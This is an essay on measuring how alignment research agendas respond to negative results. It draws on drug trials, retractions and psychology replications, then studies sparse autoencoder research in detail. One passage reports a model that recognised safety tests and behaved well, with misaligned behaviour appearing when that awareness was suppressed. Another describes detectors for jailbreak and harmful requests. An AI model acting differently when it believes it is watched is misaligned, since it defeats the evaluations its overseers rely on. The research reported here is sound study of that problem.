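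Researchers may be more willing to write up an agenda's failures when interest in it is fading. While a method is popular, someone whose experiment fails may assume the fault is their own and keep trying, or may not want to annoy colleagues and potential employers. Once interest has gone, the failure is easier to admit, and a paper explaining what went wrong may be the only one left to write. The negative result would then come out after the decline had begun, and the rest of the decline would look like an effect of that result.

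A similar problem arises in studies of job training. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter observed that trainees' earnings dropped just before they enrolled. If a bad year leads people to enrol, some of them would recover even without training, so a simple comparison will overstate the programme's effect.

The direction of the error depends on how long an agenda's slump would have lasted without the negative result. If people write up failures during a permanent decline, the study will show an effect where there was none. If the slump is temporary, the natural recovery could hide a real effect.

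Popular agendas may also attract negative results, because critics have more reason to test a method that hundreds of people use. The best-known negative papers may therefore appear near an agenda's peak. Interest in AI topics often drops quickly after a peak anyway, so a researcher who used steadily growing agendas as the comparison would wrongly attribute this drop to the negative result. Better comparisons are agendas of similar age that had grown equally fast and had also just peaked. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method allows this kind of matching, but the researcher must use only characteristics from before the negative result was published, because the result could have changed later ones.

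One way to check for reverse causation is to test, across many agendas, whether recent growth or decline predicts where negative results appear. If 8 of 20 shrinking agendas have a negative result in the following year, but only 2 of 20 growing ones do, decline is probably encouraging publication. If negative results are more common among growing agendas, popularity may be attracting critics.

For a single agenda, the dates of the experiments matter most. If a negative result went unpublished for two years and came out only after the agenda had shrunk, the timing is suspicious because the decline may have prompted publication. The SAE probing paper does not seem to fit this pattern, since it appeared less than four months after the same researchers had publicly recommended SAE probes. The most convincing cases are negative results whose timing did not depend on how the agenda was doing, such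 as a replication scheduled a year in advance or a project that had to finish when a fellowship ended.

### Tests that go beyond order

Evidence-driven updating and herding often predict the same order of events, but they make different predictions about which negative results matter, which researchers leave, and what reasons those researchers give.

If researchers respond to evidence, a negative result from a careful test of an agenda's central claim should reduce work on that agenda more than one from a weak test of a side issue. To check this, the analysis can let the size of the effect depend on the grade given to each result earlier. moderndid's *DiD with Continuous Treatments* documents software for events of varying strength, based on a method by Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna.

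Strong negative results tend to get more attention, so researchers who leave an agenda after one may be following each other rather than the evidence. A study therefore needs a separate measure of how widely people noticed each result, such as forum votes or newsletter mentions in the first month. The most informative cases are strong results that few people noticed and weak results that many people noticed.

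| Negative result | If researchers update on evidence | If researchers herd |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, known mainly to specialists | Specialists leave | Little change |
| Weak, widely discussed | Little change | Many leave |
| Strong, widely discussed | Many leave | Many leave |

Papers in the last row cannot distinguish the explanations, and unfortunately they are the ones people remember.

**The tested part of an agenda should fall more than the untested part.** Suppose 30 of the agenda's original 60 papers used the method for a task that the negative result tested, and the other 30 used it for something else. The tested part then falls to 24 papers, and the untested part grows to 39. The tested part has fallen by 38% relative to the untested part (0.80 ÷ 1.30 = 0.62).

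Comparing two parts of the same agenda removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, including funding, reputation and new models. It requires no other agendas, so it is especially useful when good comparison agendas are scarce. For SAEs, the two parts could be detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones.

However, the counts are even smaller than before, and the 95% range runs from 0.30 to 1.26. Some people may also have moved from the tested part to the untested part, which would be a sensible response to the evidence, but the comparison counts each of them twice. Equal falls in both parts would still be only weak evidence of herding.

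**If the result drove people away, those who leave should cite it.** This is the most direct test and the easiest to misread. People who leave often start writing about something unrelated, where a citation would be out of place, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the result didn't influence them. People who stay may cite the result to respond to it. If 12 of 20 leavers and 24 of 40 stayers cite it, the rate is 60% in both groups, and we can learn little from the leavers' citations about why they left.

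How people describe the result is more useful evidence than whether they cite it. Someone who describes the experiment correctly and explains why it undermines their own plans has probably thought about the evidence. If they only cite the paper and say the method "didn't work out", they may have taken both the opinion and the citation from someone else. Statements from the month of departure deserve more weight than recollections from a year later, because by then people know which reason for leaving is considered respectable.

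Interviewers can also ask researchers who left the agenda what finding would have persuaded them to stay, and when they first read the paper reporting the negative result. Someone who stopped taking on new projects in January and first read the paper in March did not stop because of it, even if they cite it in the introduction to their next paper.

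## What studies of other sciences found

Anyone planning an event study of alignment agendas needs a rough idea of how strongly and how soon researchers respond to negative results. Economists and psychologists have estimated both in other fields, but mostly by counting citations, which show what researchers mention more than what they work on. Drug development is a closer comparison because companies often announce when they stop a project.

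### Drug companies after a rival's failure

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease, and phase II is usually the first real test of whether the drug works. Krieger estimated how much more often companies dropped a project in the six months after a competitor dropped a related one than they dropped projects of the same age and disease group when no competitor had recently done so.

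| Project the competitor dropped | Change in the rate of dropping one's own | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% | +72% to +155% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% | +5% to +31% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | −5% | −14% to +5% |

Some companies gave a rival's failure as their reason for stopping a trial. In 2018, Incyte's cancer drug failed, and NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing a competitor's failed trial.

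Even after the most relevant kind of bad news, most projects did not officially stop within six months. Companies dropped an average of 1.2% of active projects each quarter, and a 109% increase brings that rate to 2.5%. Over six months, about 5 projects in 100 would stop instead of 2.4.

But companies often abandon projects without announcing it. Of the projects Krieger could follow to the study's eight-year limit, companies officially dropped 37% and moved 20% to the next phase. They did neither with the other 43%, many of which were "zombie projects" that companies still listed but no longer developed. When Krieger also counted projects with no further development as dropped, the average drop rate rose to 4% a quarter, but the relative effect of a competitor's failure was very similar. A study of alignment research that relied on stated exits would probably miss a larger share of all exits.

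Companies seem to have been learning from their rivals more than imitating them. They reacted when a rival's drug with the same mechanism as their own failed, but hardly at all when other projects for the same disease ended. Phase III projects, which already had plenty of their own data, showed no significant response to phase II failures. This is what one would expect if companies weigh a rival's result against what they already know.

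But the evidence for learning isn't conclusive. A rival's departure also leaves a larger market for the remaining companies, which could hide some imitation among those working on the same disease. The events Krieger studied combine a finding with an exit, as Google DeepMind's SAE post did. A company announces that it has stopped, usually because of disappointing results, and a competitor could be reacting to the results or to the exit.

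Companies also seemed to consider how many competitors remained. After a failure in a different disease, companies with few other competitors testing the same mechanism raised their exit rate by about 88%, while those with many raised it by only 16%. Krieger suggests that the companies with many competitors may have been waiting for the others' results, or may have been reassured that the others were still going. Krieger also describes moving into or out of a research area along with competitors as herding that could be rational.

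Companies responded to their closest competitors' failures entirely within six months, and to failures in other diseases over a slightly longer period. Krieger found no significant rise in exits during the nine months before the news. The estimate was +4%, but the 95% range ran from −21% to +38%, so some companies may have reacted to leaks. If they did, Krieger argues, the measured response to the announcement would be too small.

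Two companies testing the same mechanism might also fail independently at about the same time. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects in their first few quarters of phase II. Most of these could not have finished a trial, because the median trial lasted ten quarters. The estimates barely changed, which makes simultaneous failure an unlikely explanation.

### Fields around a retracted paper

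When a journal retracts a paper, readers learn that something was wrong with it, but often not exactly what. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied how 1,104 biomedical retractions affected related papers by other authors. They used keywords to find these papers and compared each one with the papers printed immediately before and after it in the same journal issue.

The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations relative to similar papers, and the related ones lost 5.7%. Related papers had no measurable loss when the retraction didn't cast doubt on the findings, for example because a publisher had printed an article twice or the authors had plagiarised valid findings. They lost 8.7% when the retraction left the findings in doubt, and 6.2% when it clearly invalidated them.

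When a retraction clearly invalidated a paper's findings, related papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the retracted paper's authors had deliberately deceived readers. If they had made an honest mistake, there was no measurable loss (95% range −6% to +10%). Krieger, who also worked on this study, said in Science 2.0's *Should scientists handle retractions differently?* that fraud accounted for most of the declines in citations and funding.

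Azoulay and colleagues also counted new papers, which is closer to measuring an agenda's activity. They built 565 fields around papers with invalid findings and 1,076 comparison fields around neighbouring papers in the same journals. After a retraction, the number of new papers fell by 27% relative to the comparison fields, with a 95% range from 11% to 39%. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell by 74%, but the study counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years, so a fall in papers would by itself lower the funding figure.

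Citations and new papers both kept falling for about ten years after a retraction, with no sign of recovery. Azoulay and colleagues found no decline in citations before retractions, which is some evidence against the idea that researchers resort to fraud when a field is already running out of results.

It is harder to say whether scientists had learned that these fields were unpromising or were avoiding the stigma. Academics cited related papers 5.3% less, but authors at companies cited them only 0.6% less. Companies presumably care more about whether a finding leads to a product than about what other scientists think of the field, so this difference suggests that stigma played some part. But fraud may also give people good reason to suspect other findings in the same field, and the data cannot separate that suspicion from stigma.

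Researchers can also abandon useful work when a paper is discredited. After *Science* withdrew Woo-Suk Hwang's fraudulent 2005 paper on cloned human stem cells, some researchers left the field. In late 2007, a Harvard team showed that some of the paper's lesser claims offered useful insights into other ways of producing stem cells.

Retractions seem to hurt junior scientists more than senior ones. Last authors on retracted papers, usually laboratory heads, were more likely to publish in the field again than first and middle authors. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of what happened to co-authors' other papers. The most eminent tenth lost almost no citations, while the rest lost significantly more. If alignment is similar, tracking only well-known researchers could miss most of a decline.

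### Psychology after failed replications

Most negative results in alignment involve no misconduct, so failed replications are probably a better comparison than retractions. In *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, Schafmeister (2021) examined 95 psychology studies that one large project had tried to replicate, and found little evidence that citations changed in response.

*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) looked at 98 articles from 2008 with replication attempts published in 2015. The replication attempts almost certainly came from the same project. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than 3% of papers that cited the original studies also cited the replication. Many authors may not have known about the replication, since it was one result among about a hundred.

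A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), found a clearer effect. It used 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years, with the decline growing over time. This is compatible with the two earlier studies, which had only a few years of citations after 2015, so a small effect that builds slowly would have been hard to detect.

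A modest response to one failed replication can be reasonable. Researchers usually make a replication just large enough to detect the effect the original study reported, but published effects tend to be exaggerated, so the replication is often too small to reliably detect the real effect. In an example from *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu, 2022), replications of a real effect that are designed to succeed 90% of the time succeed only 77% of the time. Vu estimates that problems of this kind would make 46% of the psychology replications fail, compared with the 64% that actually did.

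That excuse is weaker for the four cases in Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*. In each case, several laboratories jointly repeated an earlier study with 23 to 211 times as many participants and found almost no effect. Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 papers that cited the original studies and judged whether each citation was favourable. They left out papers from the year of the replication, because many would have been written before it appeared.

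One original study, published in 1998, tested ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The share of its citations that were favourable fell from 79% before the 2016 replication to 77% afterwards, and the study received slightly more citations in 2019 than in 2015. By 2019, only 18% of the papers citing it also cited the replication.

Researchers responded more to the failed replication of a 1988 study on whether facial expressions influence feelings. Yearly citations of the original study fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, although citations of other articles from the same journal and year were rising. The share of citations that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%. The share of citing papers that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41%, which suggests that researchers were still learning of it three years later.

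Across all the cases, 60 papers cited the replication but still cited the original favourably. About half of these defended the original, usually by arguing that the replication had used different methods. Alignment researchers can make the same argument when someone tests a method on a new task, and may sometimes be right. Hardwicke and colleagues consider an explicit defence a healthy response, because it at least engages with the evidence.

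In medicine, Tatsioni and others reported in 2007 that observational studies (which follow people without assigning them treatments) kept receiving favourable citations after randomised trials had strongly contradicted their claims. Hardwicke and colleagues cite this as an earlier example of the same persistence.

### Why citations are a poor measure of work

Researchers can stop running experiments on a method and still mention it in every introduction, because citing a paper takes a few seconds while building on it may take a year. About a third of the papers that Hardwicke and colleagues read contained no empirical data, because they were reviews, editorials, commentaries or similar pieces.

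Citation counts can also miss researchers who responded to a negative result. Of the 258 papers that cited the ego depletion replication by the end of 2019, only 136 also cited the 1998 study. The rest may include papers by researchers who saw no reason to mention the 1998 study after reading the replication. Azoulay and colleagues point out that authors may also omit a citation for strategic reasons, such as making their own paper look more original.

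The retraction study shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Citations to related papers fell by about 6%, but the number of new papers fell by 27%. The samples differ a little, and the citation figure covers only papers written before the retraction. Still, someone who looked only at citations would have concluded that the field had hardly reacted.

Citations are also slow to reflect doubts about a field. Replication Index's *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019) shows that citations to John Bargh, a psychologist known for work on social priming, were still increasing after Daniel Kahneman's 2012 open letter about doubts over the field. But publishing takes time, according to the post, so the increase doesn't show that the letter failed to change anyone's mind.

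### How a claim can survive negative results

Researchers who are willing to change their minds can still go on believing a false claim if they see only part of the evidence. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) models scientists who repeatedly test one claim and update their beliefs using only the published results. In the model, positive results are more likely to be published, and the scientists do not correct for this.

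Let α be the chance that a test supports a false claim, and β the chance that a test fails to support a true one. Each published result changes a reader's odds that the claim is true:

after a positive result: new odds = old odds × (1 − β) ÷ α

after a negative result: new odds = old odds × β ÷ (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, so a positive result triples the odds and a negative result halves them. Researchers in the example publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones.

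If the claim is false and researchers test it 36 times, on average they get about 7 positive results and 29 negative ones. They publish all the positive results but only 3 of the negative ones. A reader who started at odds of 1 to 9 would triple the odds for each published positive result and halve them for each published negative one, reaching about 30 to 1 in favour of the false claim. Someone who had seen all 36 results would be practically certain that it was false. In this example, belief in the false claim would tend to fall only if researchers published more than about 40% of their negative results.

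The real publication rate for negative results can be much lower. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. They published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative and presented another 5 as positive.

Under the model, one more negative result from a test no better than the earlier ones should halve a reader's odds that the claim is true, from 30 to 1 to 15 to 1, which is still a 94% chance. A negative result from a much stronger test, with false positive and false negative rates of 5%, would divide the 30 to 1 odds by 19, leaving a 61% chance. So it can be reasonable to keep working on a method after a weak negative result, but it is harder to justify ignoring one as strong as those in Hardwicke's cases.

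An alignment insider who hears about failures privately is closer to the person who saw all 36 results. Outsiders who stay after insiders have left may therefore be responding just as sensibly to the evidence they have. But the model covers only belief in a single claim, and people may stay in an agenda for other reasons, such as funding or an unfinished thesis.

### What carries over to alignment

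Drug projects in Krieger's data had a median of five competitors with the same mechanism, and many alignment agendas probably involve about as few teams. People in groups this small are likely to notice a relevant failure, unlike the psychologists who overlooked one replication among a hundred.

Negative results also appear sooner in alignment research. The median retraction in the sample of invalid papers came two years after publication, and the facial expression study was 28 years old when its replication came out. By then a finding may have reached textbooks, and people may have built careers on it. The SAE probing team reversed its conclusion within 114 days. Alignment researchers may find it easier than psychologists do to give up a method, because it has had so little time to become established.

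Shared funders could make a decline larger and more sudden. The Good Science Project quotes von Hippel's account of cold fusion, in which the US Department of Energy announced that it would not support further work and all but a few believers moved on to other research. If one foundation pays for most of an alignment agenda, its interpretation of a negative result could matter more than everyone else's. The resulting decline might still be driven by evidence, but it would reflect the foundation's judgement rather than the separate judgements of many people.

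The large effects of fraud are unlikely to apply to alignment, because most negative results there don't involve fraud. There is also less financial pressure to stop many alignment projects midway, since they mainly take a few people several months. By contrast, Krieger cites estimates of $13 million to $80 million for a phase II trial, so continuing with a doomed drug is very expensive.

Drug trials also have agreed measures of success, and companies must register the trials publicly. Researchers can more easily dispute whether a failed alignment experiment tested the right thing, so the 109% rise in exits after a rival's failure is probably near the top of what to expect in alignment.

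### Plausible responses and delays

| What the study measured | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of dropping projects after the closest rival's failure | +109% | Within six months |
| New papers in a field after a retraction for invalid findings | −27% | Growing over about ten years |
| Citations to related papers after a retraction | −6% | Growing over about ten years |
| Citations to psychology papers after a failed replication | 0 to −14% | Growing over up to 14 years |

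The rise in exits implies a smaller decline than it seems to when set beside the other figures. If 10% of an agenda's researchers normally leave in six months, and a negative result raises this to 21% for one half-year, the agenda would end up about 12% smaller than otherwise, ignoring any change in the number of newcomers. If fewer people also joined, the fall could approach the 27% found after retractions.

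A typical negative result in alignment therefore seems likely to be followed by a relative fall in papers of between zero and 30%. A larger fall is possible, especially if a major funder or employer withdraws, but these studies suggest it would be unusual.

If alignment teams react as quickly as drug companies, most of those that leave an agenda because of a negative result will decide to do so within six months. Their last papers could take up to nine more months to appear, so the publication record might not fully show the decline for 15 months. If alignment researchers react more like psychologists, the decline could continue for years, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the result from other causes.

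The smaller effects in the table would be undetectable in almost any alignment agenda. Even a 25% fall is hard to detect with fewer than about 240 papers a year. On the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a 14% fall requires about 800 papers a year, and a 6% fall requires more than 4,000.

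## Sparse autoencoders: negative results without a fall in publications

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is the best-documented case in alignment of negative results and their aftermath. Several groups found that simpler methods beat SAEs on practical tasks, and a leading team then stopped most of its SAE research and explained why. Publications on SAEs across the field show no clear fall up to October 2026, although the available counts are poor.

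### The published tests

If an SAE breaks a model's activations into readable concepts, it should help people detect, strengthen or remove those concepts. Between October 2024 and February 2025, three papers compared SAEs with simpler methods for these tasks.

The earliest of these negative results concerned unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject without damaging its other knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, it kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which left 172 questions for one small model.

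They then found SAE features that were often active on the dangerous material and rarely on ordinary text. Setting these features to zero had no useful effect, so they made the values negative. For one question, forcing a single feature to about −20 made the model almost certain of a wrong answer and did very little damage elsewhere. Using 10 to 20 features removed much of the dangerous knowledge. But this hurt the model's performance on unrelated questions more than an existing method based on fine-tuning (further training of the model) did, although it hurt predictions of ordinary web text less.

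In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods of steering, which means making a chosen concept appear in a model's answers. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and a zero on any mark makes the score zero. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on this test or on a second test of detecting concepts. The best methods for detection included difference-in-means, which subtracts the model's average activations without the concept from its average activations with it.

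The comparison was biased in both directions. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, which favoured the SAEs by ensuring that every concept had a supposedly matching feature. But the rival methods could learn from up to 144 labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE features were learned without labels and matched to concepts only through automatic descriptions.

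Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs a better chance in their probing experiments of February 2025. They expected readable features to help most when the data were poor, so they collected 113 datasets and made the task harder by using few training examples, making one class much rarer than the other, adding wrong labels, and testing on data unlike the training data.

For the first two difficulties, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. With plentiful, balanced data, this practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having SAE probes as an option would make the average result slightly worse. In the harder settings, the practitioner would choose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, again with no average gain. When the test data differed from the training data, ordinary logistic regression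 usually did better than SAE probes. At the time, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, one of them by Farrell and colleagues.

Another negative result casts doubt on whether readable SAE features are evidence of what a model has learned. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, Thomas Heap and others compared trained language models with models whose weights were still random. In several settings, SAE features from both kinds of model got similar automatic interpretability scores, even though a random model has learned no concepts. The survey lists Heap's paper by its 2026 conference version, so an event study would need the date of the first preprint.

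### The harmful-intent experiment

The Google DeepMind team reported a negative result of its own in the March 2025 post that announced its exit. Smith and colleagues wanted a task that mattered for reasons unrelated to interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful user requests, including those with jailbreaks, text meant to trick the model into complying.

They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, from different sources and with jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

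A dense linear probe can use everything in the model's activations, while an SAE probe can use only the features the researcher selects, here between one and 50. Smith and colleagues expected the dense probe to do better on familiar data but thought it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this, and so do better on unfamiliar data.

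| Detector | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| SAE probe, one feature | Could not fit the data | Worse than dense | Worse than dense |
| SAE probe, about 20 features | Good fit | Near perfect | Clearly worse than dense |

Each number is the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The SAE probes with about 20 features matched the dense probe on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

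Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations themselves, and 0.002 lower on new prompts of the familiar kind.

SAEs did help the team prepare the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the final detectors. Otherwise the dense probe would probably have learned the same accidental cues, so the comparison slightly favours the dense probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found such problems without SAEs.

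It is also unclear why the SAE probes failed. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAEs missed. One commenter pointed out that a linear probe is nearly the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the labels, an SAE could capture it accurately and still do worse than the linear probe. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request. The objection is a good one if the experiment is meant to test whether SAEs reveal the model's concepts. It matters much less to anyone who wants a detector for harmful requests, because the dense probe performs better and takes less compute.

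### Why the DeepMind team left

The team changed direction because papers on probing, unlearning and steering had similar results and there were few successes. The harmful-intent result was not enough by itself. The few clear wins over simpler methods were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code).

For an event study, the relevant results therefore began in October 2024, five months before the exit.

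The team knew much of this work first-hand. Two of the post's authors had co-written the probing paper, and a third, Arthur Conmy, had co-written the unlearning paper. Only the steering paper had no author from the team.

Later accounts suggest that the team's doubts predated all of these papers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) said that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations and learned little from it. The team then began to ask what people could do with SAEs. Some dissatisfaction therefore led the team to look for the kind of evidence that later persuaded it. Publication dates alone would not show this earlier dissatisfaction.

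The team's fuller explanation, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, appeared at about the same time. It describes a pivot "over the past year" from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems with measurable results. It repeats the argument from the failed tests and adds reasons unrelated to them. Newer models behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them. SAE research had also become crowded, and the team thought it could achieve more in less explored areas, which is close to the opposite of herding.

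One of the team's favourite examples cannot have influenced the exit, because it came about six months after the March post, though it may have strengthened the team's view. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, the model recognised the tests and behaved perfectly. When researchers suppressed this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. A steering vector made from a single pair of prompts worked best for this, outperforming SAE features.

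The exit was also partial. Smith and colleagues stopped most of their work on understanding and improving SAEs, but they kept using SAEs as a tool and said they might return to that work if they saw a promising direction. In December 2025 the team released SAEs and related tools for every layer of ten versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirmed that fundamental research on such tools was still a low priority.

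In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they are less excited about research into new SAE designs. They say they released more SAEs because of "a surge of recent work" that used them to study how models behave. The paper is dated 16 September 2025, but it cites a preprint from October, so they were still editing it after that date.

A count of the team's output would therefore include one of the largest SAE releases to date, published about nine months after the team had left SAE research. The team's statement that it was leaving is much better evidence of when its priorities changed.

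The team therefore left after a negative result, and evidence-driven updating best explains why. Smith and colleagues gave their reasons in the same month as the exit, described the experiments in detail, and had made a prediction that turned out wrong. The main doubt is how much the crowded field and new opportunities contributed. The team stressed these factors more in December than in March, perhaps because they had become more important by then, or because a successful new direction is more appealing to write about than a disappointing old one.

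### Counting the field's papers

*White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page of the 2025 shallow review, lists 44 papers under "sparse coding", the heading that covers SAEs. That is more than for any other kind of interpretability. Reverse engineering is second with 33, and pragmatic interpretability, the DeepMind team's new direction, has three.

So SAE research was still a large agenda at the end of 2025. But a single year's list cannot show whether it was growing or shrinking, and work on many of the 44 papers probably began before the March post.

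Lamsiyah and colleagues give yearly figures for the studies in their survey, which covers work on language models up to 12 October 2026. They assign each study one main topic. Dictionary design, which means inventing better SAEs, is the topic closest to the work the DeepMind team gave up.

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
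| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All other topics | 0 | 13 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |
| Share on dictionary design | 100% | 28% | 23% | 15% |

The total rises every year, but Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this is not a growth curve. They date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts for 2025.

This rule inflates the last year. Suppose researchers post 50 preprints every year, and conferences publish half of them the following year. The count for 2025 is then 25 papers from 2024 plus 25 from 2025, or 50. The count for 2026 is 25 papers from 2025 plus all 50 preprints from 2026, or 75, because conferences won't publish any of those 50 until 2027. The count appears to rise by half even though researchers posted the same number of preprints in both years.

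The survey's bibliography allows a partial correction. It includes 14 papers from the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and five from the 2025 meeting. Submissions for each meeting were due the previous autumn. Moving only these papers back a year changes the totals to 62 for 2025 and 52 for 2026 up to October, or between five and six a month in both years. A few of them may be background references that the survey leaves out of its count, and other conferences cause the same problem, so the true trend could be slightly up or slightly down.

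The sample is also selective. Lamsiyah and colleagues searched mainly in venues where language researchers publish, and included speech and multimodal work where they found it relevant. Speech and multimodal work accounts for 10 of the 13 extra studies in 2026. Without it, the total rises from 52 to 55.

The publication record does not appear to show a collapse in SAE research. A mass departure after March 2025 should have been visible by October 2026, even if the response took 15 months to show fully, but a moderate one might not be. If comparable agendas grew by 20% a year, which is Arb Research's estimate for the field, a flat count for SAEs would mean a relative fall of 17%. Based on studies of other sciences, one might expect a response of about this size. The survey has no comparison agendas, so it cannot rule out such a decline.

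### Whether the kind of work changed

Smith and colleagues recommended less effort on improving reconstruction scores and more on understanding why SAEs fail, without asking everyone to abandon SAEs. If researchers took this advice, the amount of work might hold steady while its content changed. Dictionary design's share fell from 28% to 23% to 15%, which seems to show this change.

The evidence for a decline is weaker than those percentages suggest. The number of dictionary design studies hardly changed. There were ten by mid-October 2026, a rate of about 13 a year, compared with 12 in 2025. Their share fell mainly because other topics grew, especially speech and multimodal models. Excluding that topic, the share fell from 23% in 2025 to 18% in 2026. Even the full drop from 23% to 15% is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

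The share was also lower in 2025 than in 2024, when there were fewer negative results to respond to. A fall would be expected with any new tool, since people first build it and then use it. The negative results may have sped up the change, but annual figures from 18, 53 and 66 studies can't show that they did.

Researchers also kept working on uses that had tested poorly. The survey counts 55 studies across all years that used an existing SAE to edit a model's behaviour or build a system, which is roughly what SAEs did poorly at in the steering and unlearning papers. On unlearning, *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) came out about a year after the paper by Farrell and colleagues, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) followed about a year after that.

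Some of this later work tried to repair the method. Farrell and colleagues had suppressed the chosen features wherever they were active, which caused too much collateral damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one later approach that first checks whether a prompt concerns the forbidden subject, and others that use SAE features to guide permanent changes to the model's weights. Such repairs are a reasonable response to the negative result, and they would also keep the number of publications up.

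### Criticism and defence in 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported further negative results. It tested how many features four SAE designs could recover from artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction, which much of the field had spent 2024 trying to improve, was therefore a poor sign that an SAE had found the right features.

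They also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values or close to them. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). As with the random language models, the result counts against the usual measures at least as much as against SAEs, but it removes a good part of the evidence that SAEs work.

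The critics mostly wanted better SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and found two measures whose scores could get worse the longer an SAE was trained. Chanin recommended dropping both so that developers could tell real improvements from noise. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the activations were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other. They presented these problems as a target for better training methods.

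Some of the earlier negative papers now supply tests for SAE research. The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit uses the 113 datasets from the probing study, and SAEBench includes a test based on the unlearning paper. A negative result that comes with a good benchmark gives people something to improve on, which may partly explain why publications did not fall. Because researchers can cite these papers for their benchmarks, citations are weak evidence of whether anyone gave up on SAEs.

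Others disputed the original findings. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to the steering benchmark and got SAEs to perform nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. They used labelled data to choose and name the features. Their result supports the complaint that the first comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage, but their method gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they needed no labels.

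A different 2026 benchmark, by Lamsiyah and colleagues, tested ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions edited different layers of the model, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

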